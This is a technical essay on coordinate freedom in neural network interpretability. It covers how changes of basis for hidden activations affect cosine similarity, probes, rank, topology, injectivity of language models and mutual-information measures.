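# Coordinate freedom in neural network interpretability: when an analysis should not depend on the basis chosen for internal activations

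## What it means for an analysis not to depend on coordinates

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the hidden state at that layer. Interpretability researchers study hidden states to find out what a trained network has learned and how it produces its outputs. They usually treat a hidden state as a vector, a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Some look for neurons that respond to a single topic. Others measure the angle between two hidden states, train a small classifier (a probe) to detect a property from hidden states, or add a vector to a hidden state to steer the network's behavior.

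The axes are partly a matter of choice, though. Anyone can describe the same hidden states in other coordinates and adjust the computation on either side to match, and the network will still give the same output for every input. Coordinate freedom is the requirement that an interpretability method lead to the same conclusions before and after this rewriting. The idea comes from physics, where whether two planets collide cannot depend on which way an astronomer points the axes. *Towards fully covariant machine learning* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the 1910s and above all to Einstein. John Wentworth stated the requirement for the internal states of networks in a 2022 post, in the form that follows.

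### Rewriting a layer

Take a network as a chain of hidden states $x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i)$, where $f_i$ is the computation that leads from layer $i$ to the next. Now pick one layer and a reversible map $g_i$, and describe that layer's hidden states by $x'_i = g_i(x_i)$. The computations on either side have to change too:

$$f'_{i-1} = g_i \circ f_{i-1}, \qquad f'_i = f_i \circ g_i^{-1}.$$

The circle means "apply the function on the right first". The step into the layer now ends with the change of coordinates $g_i$, and the step out begins by undoing it. Together the two steps give $f_i \circ g_i^{-1} \circ g_i \circ f_{i-1}$, which equals the original $f_i \circ f_{i-1}$ because the middle pair cancels. Every later layer therefore receives the same numbers as before, and the output does not change. We can also change coordinates at every layer at once, if each step begins by undoing the change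 at the layer it leaves and ends by applying the change at the layer it enters.

If the next step multiplies the activations $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, a change of coordinates by an invertible matrix $D$ gives $h' = Dh$ and $W' = WD^{-1}$, so $W'h' = Wh$. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) calls this a gauge freedom, the physicists' term for a choice of description that changes nothing observable.

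Two neurons are enough to see how much such a change can do. Suppose a layer has hidden state $u=(1,0)$ for one input and $v=(0,1)$ for another, and the network's output is the sum of the two neurons. The readout, meaning the weights that turn the hidden state into the output, is then $(1,1)$, and both outputs are 1. Let

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad D^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

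Multiplying by $D$ replaces the first coordinate with the sum of both and keeps the second. So $u$ stays at $(1,0)$ and $v$ moves to $(1,1)$. The new readout is $(1,1)D^{-1}=(1,0)$, and both outputs are still 1.

The network's outputs are unchanged, but a researcher who looks inside would report different results. The cosine between the two states, the usual measure of how similar their directions are, was 0 and is now $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, so two states that looked unrelated now look similar. The second neuron used to produce the whole output for $v$. Its weight is now zero, so deleting it would change no output, although its activation still differs between the two inputs.

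Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, draws the general conclusion that the function a network computes does not determine its hidden activations, which also depend on the choice of parameters. Cosma Shalizi, in *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), compares the situation to the "rotation problem" of factor analysis, where a statistician explains many measured variables by a few hidden factors and can rotate the factors without making the fit any worse. If networks have a similar problem, he thinks, there is good reason not to read particular units as standing for particular features. Unit 37 may respond to a grandmother's face in one network while an equivalent network has no unit that does. He works the argument out only for purely linear layers and adds that nonlinearities will complicate it.

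### What may move and what must stay

A method that returns a vector has to express it in some coordinate system, so we can't require all of its numbers to stay the same when the coordinates change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) therefore sets separate requirements for the procedure $F$ that extracts an object $m$ from the hidden states $\phi$ and for the claim $P$ that a researcher makes about that object. The procedure should be equivariant, which means that a change of coordinates $g$ transforms its result correspondingly: $F(g\cdot\phi)=g\cdot F(\phi)$. The claim should be invariant, which means that it is true of the transformed object exactly when it is true of the original: $P(g\cdot m)=P(m)$. If both hold, the verdict $P(F(\phi))$ is the same in every coordinate system.

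A common procedure in steering research subtracts the average hidden state of one group of inputs from the average of another. With one input in each group, the example gives $v-u=(-1,1)$. In the new coordinates the same subtraction gives $(1,1)-(1,0)=(0,1)$, which is $D$ applied to $(-1,1)$. The procedure is equivariant, since it finds the same displacement and only the numbers describing it change. The claim that moving along this displacement leaves the output unchanged is true in both coordinate systems, since $(1,1)\cdot(-1,1)=0$ and $(1,0)\cdot(0,1)=0$. But the claim that the displacement involves both neurons is true only in the old coordinates. A researcher can therefore use an equivariant procedure and still make a claim about its result that depends on the coordinates.

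Readouts obey a different rule from hidden states. Hidden states, and differences between them, get multiplied by $D$. A readout $w$, written as a column, gets multiplied by the transposed inverse, $D^{-\top}$. The two factors cancel when readout and state meet:

$$w'^{\top}h' = w^{\top}D^{-1}Dh = w^{\top}h.$$

A readout's weights change the way unit prices do. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every length by 100 and divides every price per unit of length by 100, so the bill stays the same. A gradient lists how much the output rises per unit of each coordinate, so by the chain rule it transforms like a readout. If the change of coordinates also shifts every state by a fixed vector $t$, the shift cancels in differences between states, and a readout with an additive constant $b$ gives the same output if the constant becomes $b-w'^{\top}t$.

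A computer stores both readouts and displacements as lists of $d$ numbers, so they are easy to confuse. In the example, the list $(1,1)$ becomes $(1,0)$ if it is a readout, but $D(1,1)=(2,1)$ if it is a displacement added to the hidden state. A researcher who trains a probe and then adds its weights to the hidden state as a steering vector would therefore perform different interventions in two descriptions of the same network. Yao and colleagues prove that the only conversion from readouts to displacements that is consistent under every invertible change of coordinates sends every readout to zero. For linear conversions, uniform scaling is enough to show this. If $D$ multiplies states by $c$, it divides readouts by $c$, so a linear conversion $T$ would need $T(w)/c = c\,T(w)$ for every nonzero $c$, which requires $T(w)=0$.

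An inner product, a rule that assigns lengths and angles, provides a conversion, but choosing one adds an assumption to the analysis. The problem disappears for rotations because the transposed inverse of a rotation is the rotation itself, so someone who considers only rotations may not notice the difference.

### Which changes count

Everything so far depends on which maps count as changes of coordinates. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines invariance only relative to a named group of transformations. The table lists the classes that matter here from smallest to largest, and each row includes the changes in the row above it.

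| Class | What it does to the coordinates | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | Reorders them | Every neuron's activations, apart from its place in the list |
| Signed permutations | Also flips some signs | The size of every single activation |
| Orthogonal maps, O(d) | Rotates or reflects the whole space | Lengths, distances and angles |
| Invertible linear maps, GL(d) | Also stretches and shears | Rank, the dimension of subspaces, whether some linear readout recovers a property |
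| Affine maps | Also shifts the origin | Straight lines and parallels, whether a linear readout with an added constant recovers a property |
| Smooth reversible maps | Also bends | Which inputs share a hidden state, and the topology of the set of states |

Some useful classes fall outside this chain. Rescaling each neuron by its own positive factor is an invertible linear map, but it is orthogonal only if every factor is 1. Yao and colleagues also use similarities, which combine an orthogonal map with one uniform rescaling and so preserve angles but not lengths.

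Whether a quantity is "coordinate-free" depends on which class of coordinate changes is allowed. Cosine similarity is coordinate-free if the class is O(d), since rotations preserve angles, but not if it is GL(d), as the two-neuron example shows. The answer also depends on the class for most other quantities in common use. In Yao and colleagues' audit, every affine change of coordinates preserves the exact rank of a set of centred activations, similarities preserve cosines, only maps that keep distances preserve the norm of an activation, and only signed permutations preserve a penalty on the number and size of active coordinates.

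A larger class of transformations makes the requirement stricter, and fewer quantities satisfy it. Because any method can pass if the class is made small enough, Yao and colleagues measure the strength of a claim by the largest class under which it holds. They also require a claim about the model to hold under at least every function-preserving change that the architecture permits. Otherwise, it would take different values on two sets of weights that compute the same function. The class can also be too large. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word vectors whose axes already run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Treating all rotations of those vectors as equivalent would discard the directions of the axes, which are what make them readable.

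At the last layer of a network, one can derive the class of transformations instead of choosing it. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that compute identical output scores from their final hidden states with linear readouts. They prove that a unique invertible linear map connects the two sets of hidden states, provided that the hidden states span the whole space and both readout matrices have full rank $d$. A full-rank readout loses no information, so a linear map can recover the hidden state from the scores. Because the two models' scores agree, each model's states are a linear function of the other's. If the readouts include an additive constant, the map is affine.

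The two-neuron example fails the rank condition because its readout has a single row, so its rank is 1 rather than the required 2. The output therefore fixes only the sum of the coordinates, and another network with the same output could have any value in its second neuron. A language model's readout has a row for each of many thousands of possible next tokens, far more than the condition requires, so the condition is plausible there. The theorem does not apply to earlier layers, which have no linear readout to the output.

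One could object to requiring coordinate independence at all, because training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the network being studied, even if other networks could compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that the fact concerns the weights together with the training procedure that produced them, and that anyone who claims it holds more generally needs evidence that it recurs across random seeds and training runs. I see no fault in this reply, but it turns a mathematical question into an experimental one.

 

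Villar and colleagues take from physics a distinction between passive and active symmetries. A passive symmetry comes from the investigator's choice of description and holds by definition, while an active symmetry is a regularity of the world that an experiment could refute. Rewriting by $D$ is a passive symmetry, so it preserves the outputs by definition and needs no experimental check. Whether the coordinates produced by training carry information of their own is an empirical question. Klabunde and colleagues report one reason to think they may: Kornblith and colleagues objected to invariance under all invertible linear maps partly because neural network training is not invariant to them.

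### Changes that fit into the existing weights

The rewriting formula allows any reversible map, but the rewritten step $g_i \circ f_{i-1}$ may not be a layer of the kind the architecture has. For two linear layers in a row, it is whenever the map is linear and invertible. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) writes such a network as $W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$. Replacing $W_1$ with $DW_1$, $b_1$ with $Db_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2D^{-1}$ leaves the function unchanged for every invertible matrix $D$. Only the values of existing weights and biases change, so the architecture stays the same.

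Most layers also apply an activation function to each neuron separately, which prevents this folding for most matrices. The common ReLU function, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero. If the values going into a ReLU are multiplied by the $D$ of the example, no invertible matrix $B$ can compensate afterwards, because none satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(Dz)=B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every $z$. Take $z=(1,-1)$. Without $D$, the ReLU returns $(1,0)$. With $D$, its input is $(0,-1)$ and it returns $(0,0)$, but no invertible matrix turns $(1,0)$ into zero. Doubling one neuron's input can still be compensated for, because the ReLU then doubles its output and the next layer can halve the corresponding weight.

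Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which matrices pass through an activation function in this way. For ReLU they are exactly the permutations combined with a positive rescaling of each neuron, and for sigmoid they are only the permutations. Zhao and colleagues note that tanh allows sign flips as well as permutations. Godfrey and colleagues also prove that if an activation function is nonlinear and differentiable except at finitely many points, every such matrix is a permutation times a diagonal matrix. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) restates this theorem, and *Relative Representations* (2024) lists ReLU, GELU and sigmoid among the functions for which it holds.

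Godfrey and colleagues also tested a small, trained convolutional image classifier. They multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a random matrix, applied just before the ReLU, then froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy when the matrix was a permutation with positive rescaling than when it was a random rotation. This fits the algebra, since the next layer can exactly undo a permutation with positive rescaling but not a random rotation. The experiment measures how well further training repairs the damage, which is a looser test than checking whether two functions are identical.

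If a general matrix $D$ is placed after a ReLU, the next layer can absorb $D^{-1}$, so the network's outputs stay the same. But $D$ itself has to remain in the network as an added map, because no choice of weights in the ReLU layer before it can produce $D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)$. Whether a change folds into the weights affects how much a failure counts. If a method's result changes under a rewriting that folds into the weights, the method gives different answers for two networks that have the same architecture and compute the same function, and someone might have trained either one. If the result changes only under an added map, a defender of the method can answer that the activation function singles out the neurons' axes and that the rewritten network is artificial. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which changes fold into the weights depends on the component.

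### Testing a method

We can test any method for dependence on coordinates. We first choose a class of coordinate changes, draw one from it, rewrite the network accordingly, and confirm that the outputs agree with the original network's up to rounding error. We then rerun the whole analysis on the rewritten network, map its result back into the old coordinates, and compare it with the original result.

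Cain did this for cosine similarity. He trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, then inserted an invertible matrix after a hidden layer and put its inverse into the final classifier. The predictions all stayed the same, and the output scores differed by at most about 0.000015, but the cosines between pairs of hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each state's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of states in both lists divided by the number in at least one, was 0.72. Two lists of ten with that index share between eight and nine members, so about 16% of the neighbours changed. Cain's own estimate of roughly 28% overstates the effect because it treats the index as the fraction of neighbours that stayed the same.

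On a convolutional network for the CIFAR-10 image set, the cosines changed less, by 0.05, and the overlap was again 0.72. When Cain varied the matrix, the effect grew with its condition number, the ratio between its strongest and weakest stretching. At a ratio of 1, the matrix is orthogonal, so the cosines did not change. At a ratio of 20, the single nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of the states. The size of these changes is weak evidence about the networks, since it depends on how much stretching the experimenter chooses. The results do establish that cosine similarity passes the test for O(d) and fails it for GL(d) on working networks with added maps of the kind just described.

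The rule for mapping a result back to the original coordinates depends on the kind of object. One multiplies a displacement by $D^{-1}$ and a readout by $D^{\top}$. In the two-neuron example, the correct rule takes the rewritten readout $(1,0)$ back to $(1,1)$, whereas the rule for displacements would leave it at $(1,0)$ and make a sound method look faulty. For a probe $f$ of any shape, Lee and Kondor give the general form of the counterpart in the new coordinates as $f\circ g^{-1}$, which assigns every input the same score as before. The method must also be able to find that counterpart. If it searches only among probes that use a few neurons, the counterpart may lie outside the search, and a property that looked accessible in one coordinate system will then look inaccessible in the other. Methods that start from random numbers also need a baseline for how much the result varies when one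 reruns the analysis on the unchanged network.

Tests of this kind predate the current debate about hidden states. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues proposed "implementation invariance" as an axiom for attribution methods, which assign credit for an output to parts of the input. The axiom requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions. In 2019 Kindermans and colleagues found that some such methods give different attributions when a constant is added to the inputs in a way that doesn't change the output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) builds on this work and applies the test to gradients with respect to the weights. It examines whether engineering decisions based on those gradients, such as which weights to prune, stay the same when the network is rewritten without changing its function. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving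 Reparameterizations* (2026) tests 1,500 contexts under five such rewritings each and finds that a count of components in the activations changes even though the function does not.

That study does not treat any count as the correct one. The test can show that a conclusion depends on the coordinates even when the correct conclusion is unknown. But because the test does not check whether a conclusion is correct, passing it proves little. For example, a method that returned seven for every network would pass for every class of changes in the table.

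## What survives if every reversible transformation is allowed

John Wentworth stated the requirement for the internal states of networks in his 2022 post *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*. He asks what an interpretability method could still assign meaning to if the widest possible class of coordinate changes were allowed. He allows any smooth reversible map at any layer, so a researcher may bend the space of hidden states as well as rotate and stretch it.

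### Rank, level sets and topology

Wentworth begins with bottlenecks. Suppose a layer turns one 512-dimensional hidden state into another, but 22 numbers computed from the old state are enough to compute the new one. The layer then has the form $f_i = F\circ G$, where $G$ produces the 22-number summary and $F$ expands it again. If the coordinates change on both sides of the layer, the rewritten step is

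$$f'_i = g_{i+1}\circ f_i\circ g_i^{-1} = (g_{i+1}\circ F)\circ(G\circ g_i^{-1}).$$

The new summary, $G\circ g_i^{-1}$, undoes the change of coordinates and then computes the same 22 numbers as before, so the bottleneck survives every reversible change.

Wentworth suggests finding bottlenecks by computing the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of partial derivatives that approximates the layer near one hidden state. If the layer factors through 22 numbers, $J$ has rank 22 or less everywhere. A change of coordinates replaces $J$ with $BJA^{-1}$ for some invertible $A$ and $B$, which does not change the rank. A suitable $A$ and $B$ turn any matrix of rank $r$ into one with $r$ ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the rank is the only property of a layer that survives near a single hidden state.

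More survives over the whole space. Wentworth shows this with functions from the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} to itself. One sends three inputs to one output and two to another, while a second sends four inputs to one output and the fifth to another. Both factor through a set of two values, but no relabelling turns one into the other, because relabelling cannot change how many inputs share an output. Mathematicians call the set of all inputs with a given output a level set. The level sets have sizes 3 and 2 for the first function and 4 and 1 for the second. For a single function between finite sets of given sizes, the level set sizes determine every other invariant. If two functions have level sets of the same sizes, one can pair up level sets of equal size, relabel the inputs so that each pair matches, and then relabel the outputs to match.

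In the continuous case, a smooth reversible map can stretch an interval into a whole line, so size is not a useful invariant. Only the topology of the set of inputs that produce a given output remains, such as whether the set is a line, a circle, two circles or a knot.

The rank of the Jacobian does not capture all of this. One example is the map that sends every point of the plane except the origin to the point of the unit circle in the same direction. Its Jacobian has rank 1 everywhere, so near any given point one number, the angle, determines the output. But no single continuous number determines the output everywhere. Such a number would return to its starting value after one trip around the circle, so it would take the same value for two different outputs.

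### Approximate rank and chains of layers

Wentworth wants to look for Jacobians that are *approximately* low-rank, but approximate rank, unlike exact rank, depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.001)$ shrinks the second coordinate almost to nothing, so a researcher might reasonably treat it as having rank 1. Multiplying the second output coordinate by 1,000 turns the matrix into the identity, which shrinks nothing. Calling a direction negligible therefore requires a way to compare lengths before and after the layer. Singular values, the usual tool, provide one, but only orthogonal changes of coordinates preserve them.

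Exact rank survives every reversible transformation, but it is rarely informative, because a matrix with randomly drawn weights has full rank with probability one. A narrow layer limits the rank, but that limit is already clear from the architecture. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian's rank at a given input cannot exceed the number of active neurons, because small changes to the input do not pass through a neuron whose ReLU is off. This limit is more informative because it depends on the learned weights and varies from input to input.

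The argument about the Jacobian also treats one layer at a time. In a network, neighbouring layers share the hidden state between them, so a change of coordinates that simplifies one layer's matrix also alters the next layer's. Let $A_1=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, and let the next matrix $A_2$ be either $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ or $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$. Each matrix has rank 1, but the product $A_2A_1$ has rank 1 in the first case and rank 0 in the second, and no change of coordinates can remove that difference.

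For linear networks, only the ranks of the matrices and of all products of consecutive matrices survive. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, describe chains of matrices with the coordinates free at every layer, including the input and output. Two chains of the same widths are equivalent exactly when these ranks agree. Two $2\times2$ matrices in a row fall into ten classes. There are nine possible pairs of ranks, and each pair determines the rank of the product, except that two matrices of rank 1 can have a product of rank 1 or 0. An example in the paper lists only the six classes whose product is zero. If all the matrices are square and invertible, there is only one class, so a trained network and a random one are equivalent.

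The same paper gives an exact version of Wentworth's main complaint, that full coordinate freedom makes sparsity meaningless. Every class contains a chain whose matrices consist of zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in any row or column. Any linear network, trained or random, therefore has coordinates in which all its layers are extremely sparse, so finding such coordinates reveals nothing about what the network learned.

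### Where a restriction could come from

Wentworth does not expect full coordinate freedom to solve most of interpretability. He guesses that low-dimensional summaries would account for a bit less than half of it and that topology would add a small amount, but he offers no experimental evidence for these proportions. Since he thinks sparsity should play a large part in any working theory, he concludes that the set of allowed transformations must be restricted, and he considers what could justify the restriction.

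The data could provide some structure, since pixels have neighbours and words have an order, and an arbitrary transformation of the input would destroy both. Wentworth hesitates to use this structure because the researcher would be bringing in outside knowledge, when the aim is to use only what the network has learned. Commenters replied that some of the structure persists beyond the input. A convolutional layer combines only nearby pixels, and a transformer keeps a separate position for each token.

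Wentworth finds the random initialization of the parameters more promising. Some coordinate system makes every layer sparse, but a slight change in the parameters that hardly affects behavior might require a completely different one. An interpretation that relied on such coordinates would be fragile, so one could allow only transformations that are not very sensitive to the parameters. His remaining candidate is the training procedure, stochastic gradient descent. If it favors certain coordinates, he would rather study the whole training process in a coordinate-free way, though he suspects this would mostly lead back to parameter sensitivity.

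One commenter on the post points out a connection it had missed to the statistical theory of identifiability, the study of how far a model's behavior determines its parameters. The commenter suggests allowing only transformations whose result can still be written, at least approximately, as a neural network. For ReLU networks, the commenter says, this leaves permutations and rescalings, the same transformations that Godfrey and colleagues found to pass through a ReLU.

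This holds except on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of the parameters has probability zero of landing in. The exceptions are networks that a smaller network could replace. For example, if two ReLU neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, the next layer can divide their combined outgoing weight between them in any proportion. The commenter thinks training pushes real networks close to this set, and points out that engineers can easily prune them. If so, trained networks have symmetries beyond permutations and rescalings, at least approximately, and the exact theorems do not cover approximate symmetries.

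Another commenter observed that activation functions such as ReLU already give the network a privileged basis. This is an objection to allowing any rotation, but it doesn't apply when every reversible transformation is allowed, because the step rewritten in the new coordinates can include a ReLU as easily as any other function.

### Fixing the input and output is not enough

Even when the data stays in its original coordinates, the coordinates of every hidden layer can still change. Consider a linear network with one hidden layer, $y=W_2W_1x$. As before, a change of coordinates $D$ in the hidden layer leaves the end-to-end matrix $W_2W_1$ unchanged. By a classical result, the first fundamental theorem for the general linear group, any polynomial in the entries of $W_1$ and $W_2$ that has the same value for every $D$ is a polynomial in the entries of $W_2W_1$. *Polynomial Invariant Theory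 of the Classical Groups* (Westrich, 2011) states the theorem for pairs of complex matrices, and it carries over to real ones.

*Tensor fundamental theorems of invariant theory* (2020) gives the same theorem in terms of vectors and covectors, here the columns of $W_1$ and the rows of $W_2$. Every polynomial invariant is built from pairings of a readout with a hidden state. Applying the theorem to each hidden layer in turn extends it to deeper linear networks. A polynomial measure that is unchanged by every invertible transformation of the hidden layers therefore contains no information about those layers beyond what can be learned from the inputs and outputs.

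Exact rank escapes the theorem because it is not a polynomial. The two-neuron network from before has $W_1$ equal to the identity and $W_2=(1,1)$, and in the new coordinates these become

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=(1,0).$$

Multiplying the second hidden coordinate by a number $t$ changes the second row of $W_1$ to $(0,t)$ and leaves that coordinate's readout weight at zero. If $t$ is nonzero, the result is the original network in other coordinates, and $W_1$ has rank 2. If $t=0$, the result is a different network, whose second neuron never activates, and $W_1$ has rank 1. The end-to-end matrix is $(1,1)$ in both cases. The rank of $W_1$ distinguishes the two networks, but no invariant that varies continuously with the weights can, because it has the same value for every nonzero $t$ and therefore also at $t=0$.

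With nonlinear changes of coordinates, even the division of the computation into layers disappears. Let $x_0$ be the input, let $f_0,\dots,f_{L-1}$ be the steps that lead to the last hidden state $x_L$, and let $f_L$ turn $x_L$ into the output. Suppose all the steps before $f_L$ are reversible. For each hidden layer choose

$$g_i=(f_{i-1}\circ\cdots\circ f_0)^{-1}.$$

This map takes a hidden state back to the input that produced it, so $x'_i=x_0$ at every layer. Since $g_{i+1}=g_i\circ f_i^{-1}$, the rewritten steps are

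$$f'_i=g_{i+1}\circ f_i\circ g_i^{-1}=\mathrm{id}, \qquad f'_L=f_L\circ g_L^{-1}=f_L\circ f_{L-1}\circ\cdots\circ f_0.$$

If every step before the last is reversible, a researcher can choose coordinates in which those steps copy their input and the last step computes the whole function. For example, a network that doubles a number, cubes the result and adds 1 would pass $x$ along unchanged twice and then compute $8x^3+1$. If the last step is reversible too, the researcher can put the whole computation in any layer by choosing coordinates in which the hidden states before that layer equal the input and those after it equal the output. Which layer performs a given computation therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

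The derivation needs only that different inputs never arrive at the same hidden state. Each $g_i$ then has to be defined only on the hidden states that actually occur. The derivation can therefore apply even to layers that are not reversible, such as ReLUs and the normalization steps in a transformer, which discard information.

### Language models give every prompt its own hidden state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this weaker condition holds for almost all language models of the current type. They consider decoder-only transformers, which read a prompt token by token (tokens are words or parts of words) and predict the next token. With probability one, any two different prompts lead to different final-layer hidden states at the last token, which means that the map from prompts to these hidden states is injective.

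The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and initial parameters drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. It also assumes that every component is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point. GELU and tanh qualify, but ReLU doesn't, because of its kink at zero. Under these assumptions, the squared distance between the hidden states of two different prompts is a real-analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues construct parameters that give the two prompts different hidden states, so the function isn't zero everywhere. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the parameters that give at least one pair the same hidden state also form a set of measure zero.

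The paper also shows that training leaves the probability of a collision at zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, because no such step can map a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero. Someone can still force a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding (the vector the network initially uses to represent a token).

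The paper also reports a search for collisions in trained models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. The search used 100,000 prompts from four datasets and compared about five billion pairs of last-token states at several depths. No pair was closer than the collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. A second search, in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. It compared more than 343 billion pairs per model and also found no collisions. Models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits had no collisions either, although the theorem does not cover rounding.

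A reversible change of coordinates preserves whether two states are identical, but it can change the distance between them. A researcher could multiply all the hidden states by a tiny number, compensate in the next layer, and push every distance below the threshold. The search therefore supports the theorem in the models' own coordinates, and the margins it found depend on those coordinates.

The theorem is a problem for full coordinate freedom. If no two prompts share a final state, no two can share the complete set of states at any earlier layer, so every level set up to the last hidden layer contains a single prompt. Topology adds no information, because finitely many prompts produce only isolated points. In two or more dimensions, a smooth reversible map can carry any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length, by moving the points one at a time along paths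 that avoid the rest. So a change of coordinates can carry a trained model's final state for each prompt to the final state that an untrained model of the same width produces for that prompt.

Sutter and colleagues had proved a narrower injectivity result, for the full set of hidden states at random initialization. They also showed that a flexible enough change of coordinates can map any algorithm onto any network.

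Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails to find something about the prompt, the cause cannot be missing information. But a randomly initialized model also contains this information, so its presence is not evidence of what a model has learned.

Recovering the prompt is a separate problem from storing it. The SIPIT algorithm recovers it from left to right. At each position, it runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed hidden state. Given the hidden states at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average. A version that tried tokens in random order took more than an hour.

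Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on the same model. They adjusted a continuous stand-in for each token by gradient descent and chose an actual token only at the end. On ten-token prompts, their standard setting recovered 66.9% exactly. Doubling the optimization steps and testing up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in their direct comparison, so the failures came from the search, not from different prompts having the same hidden states. Frequent function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others, caused most of the failures. How easily someone can extract the information thus depends on distances and on the extraction method, and arbitrary changes of coordinates preserve neither.

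### Mutual information

Researchers who want a number that is unaffected by any reversible change usually turn to mutual information. For an input $X$ and a hidden state $T$, it measures how much knowing $T$ reduces uncertainty about $X$:

$$I(X;T)=H(X)-H(X\mid T).$$

Here $H(X)$ is the entropy of the input and $H(X\mid T)$ is the entropy that remains once $T$ is known. Relabelling $T$ reversibly loses no information, so it cannot change the mutual information. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, name this invariance as one of the measure's attractions.

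In a deterministic injective network, however, $T$ identifies $X$ exactly, so the remaining entropy is zero and $I(X;T)=H(X)$ at every layer, whatever the weights. Every layer also contains as much information about any property $Y$ of the input as the raw input does. For continuous inputs, $I(X;T)$ is infinite in networks with activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends this conclusion to leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, and calls $I(X;T)$ vacuous for almost all network parameters.

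This became important in a dispute about why deep learning works. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked hidden layers during training in the "information plane", which plots how much information a layer contains about the input against how much it contains about the correct label. They reported a long phase of compression, in which information about the input fell. Saxe and colleagues challenged the theory in 2018. Both groups estimated mutual information by binning. They divided each neuron's range into intervals and treated two hidden states as equal if each neuron's value fell in the same interval in both.

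Goldfeld and colleagues point out that the true value could not have fallen in those networks. They repeated the measurement with different bin sizes on the original network, which had 4,096 equally likely inputs. As the bins shrank, the curves approached a constant 8.3 nats, the natural logarithm of 4,096, so the compression was an effect of the bins.

The binned curves still measured clustering, according to Goldfeld and colleagues. During training, hidden states of inputs from the same class move closer together, so more of them land in the same bin and the estimate falls. Clustering depends on distances, and the bins have a fixed width along each neuron's axis, so what the curves show about training depends on the coordinates and can change under a rotation or a stretch.

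To get a well-defined quantity, the paper adds Gaussian noise of equal strength to every hidden neuron. Suppose a neuron receives four equally likely inputs, three from one class and one from another. If the four activations remain distinguishable despite the noise, the neuron carries 2 bits of information about the input. If training moves the three activations from the same class so close together that the noise hides their differences, only the class can be recovered, and the information falls to about 0.81 bits. The experiments found such compression in some cases, and the information always tracked the degree of clustering. The paper also reports evidence that compression may not cause better generalization.

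These networks are trained with the noise, and small amounts do little harm. On handwritten digits, a network averaged 50 validation errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05. But noise of equal strength in every direction also sets a unit of length. If a researcher stretches the hidden states and then adds the same noise, the measure's value changes. Only transformations that preserve distances keep the value the same, so adding noise makes the measure informative but removes most of its invariance.

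### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, deliberately give up full invariance. They illustrate the problem with Shannon's definition with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is nearly useless to anyone else.

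Their definition therefore starts with a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer is able to use. A predictor $f$ takes a hidden state $t$ and returns a probability for each possible value $y$ of the property $Y$. The uncertainty that remains is the loss of the best available predictor,

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid T)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log f[t](y)\right],$$

and the usable information is the improvement over predicting without the hidden state:

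$$I_{\mathcal V}(T\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid T).$$

The observer must always be allowed to ignore $T$, so the result is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every predictor, the definition reduces to mutual information. With linear predictors and Gaussian errors of fixed size, it gives the share of variance that a linear regression explains, up to a constant factor.

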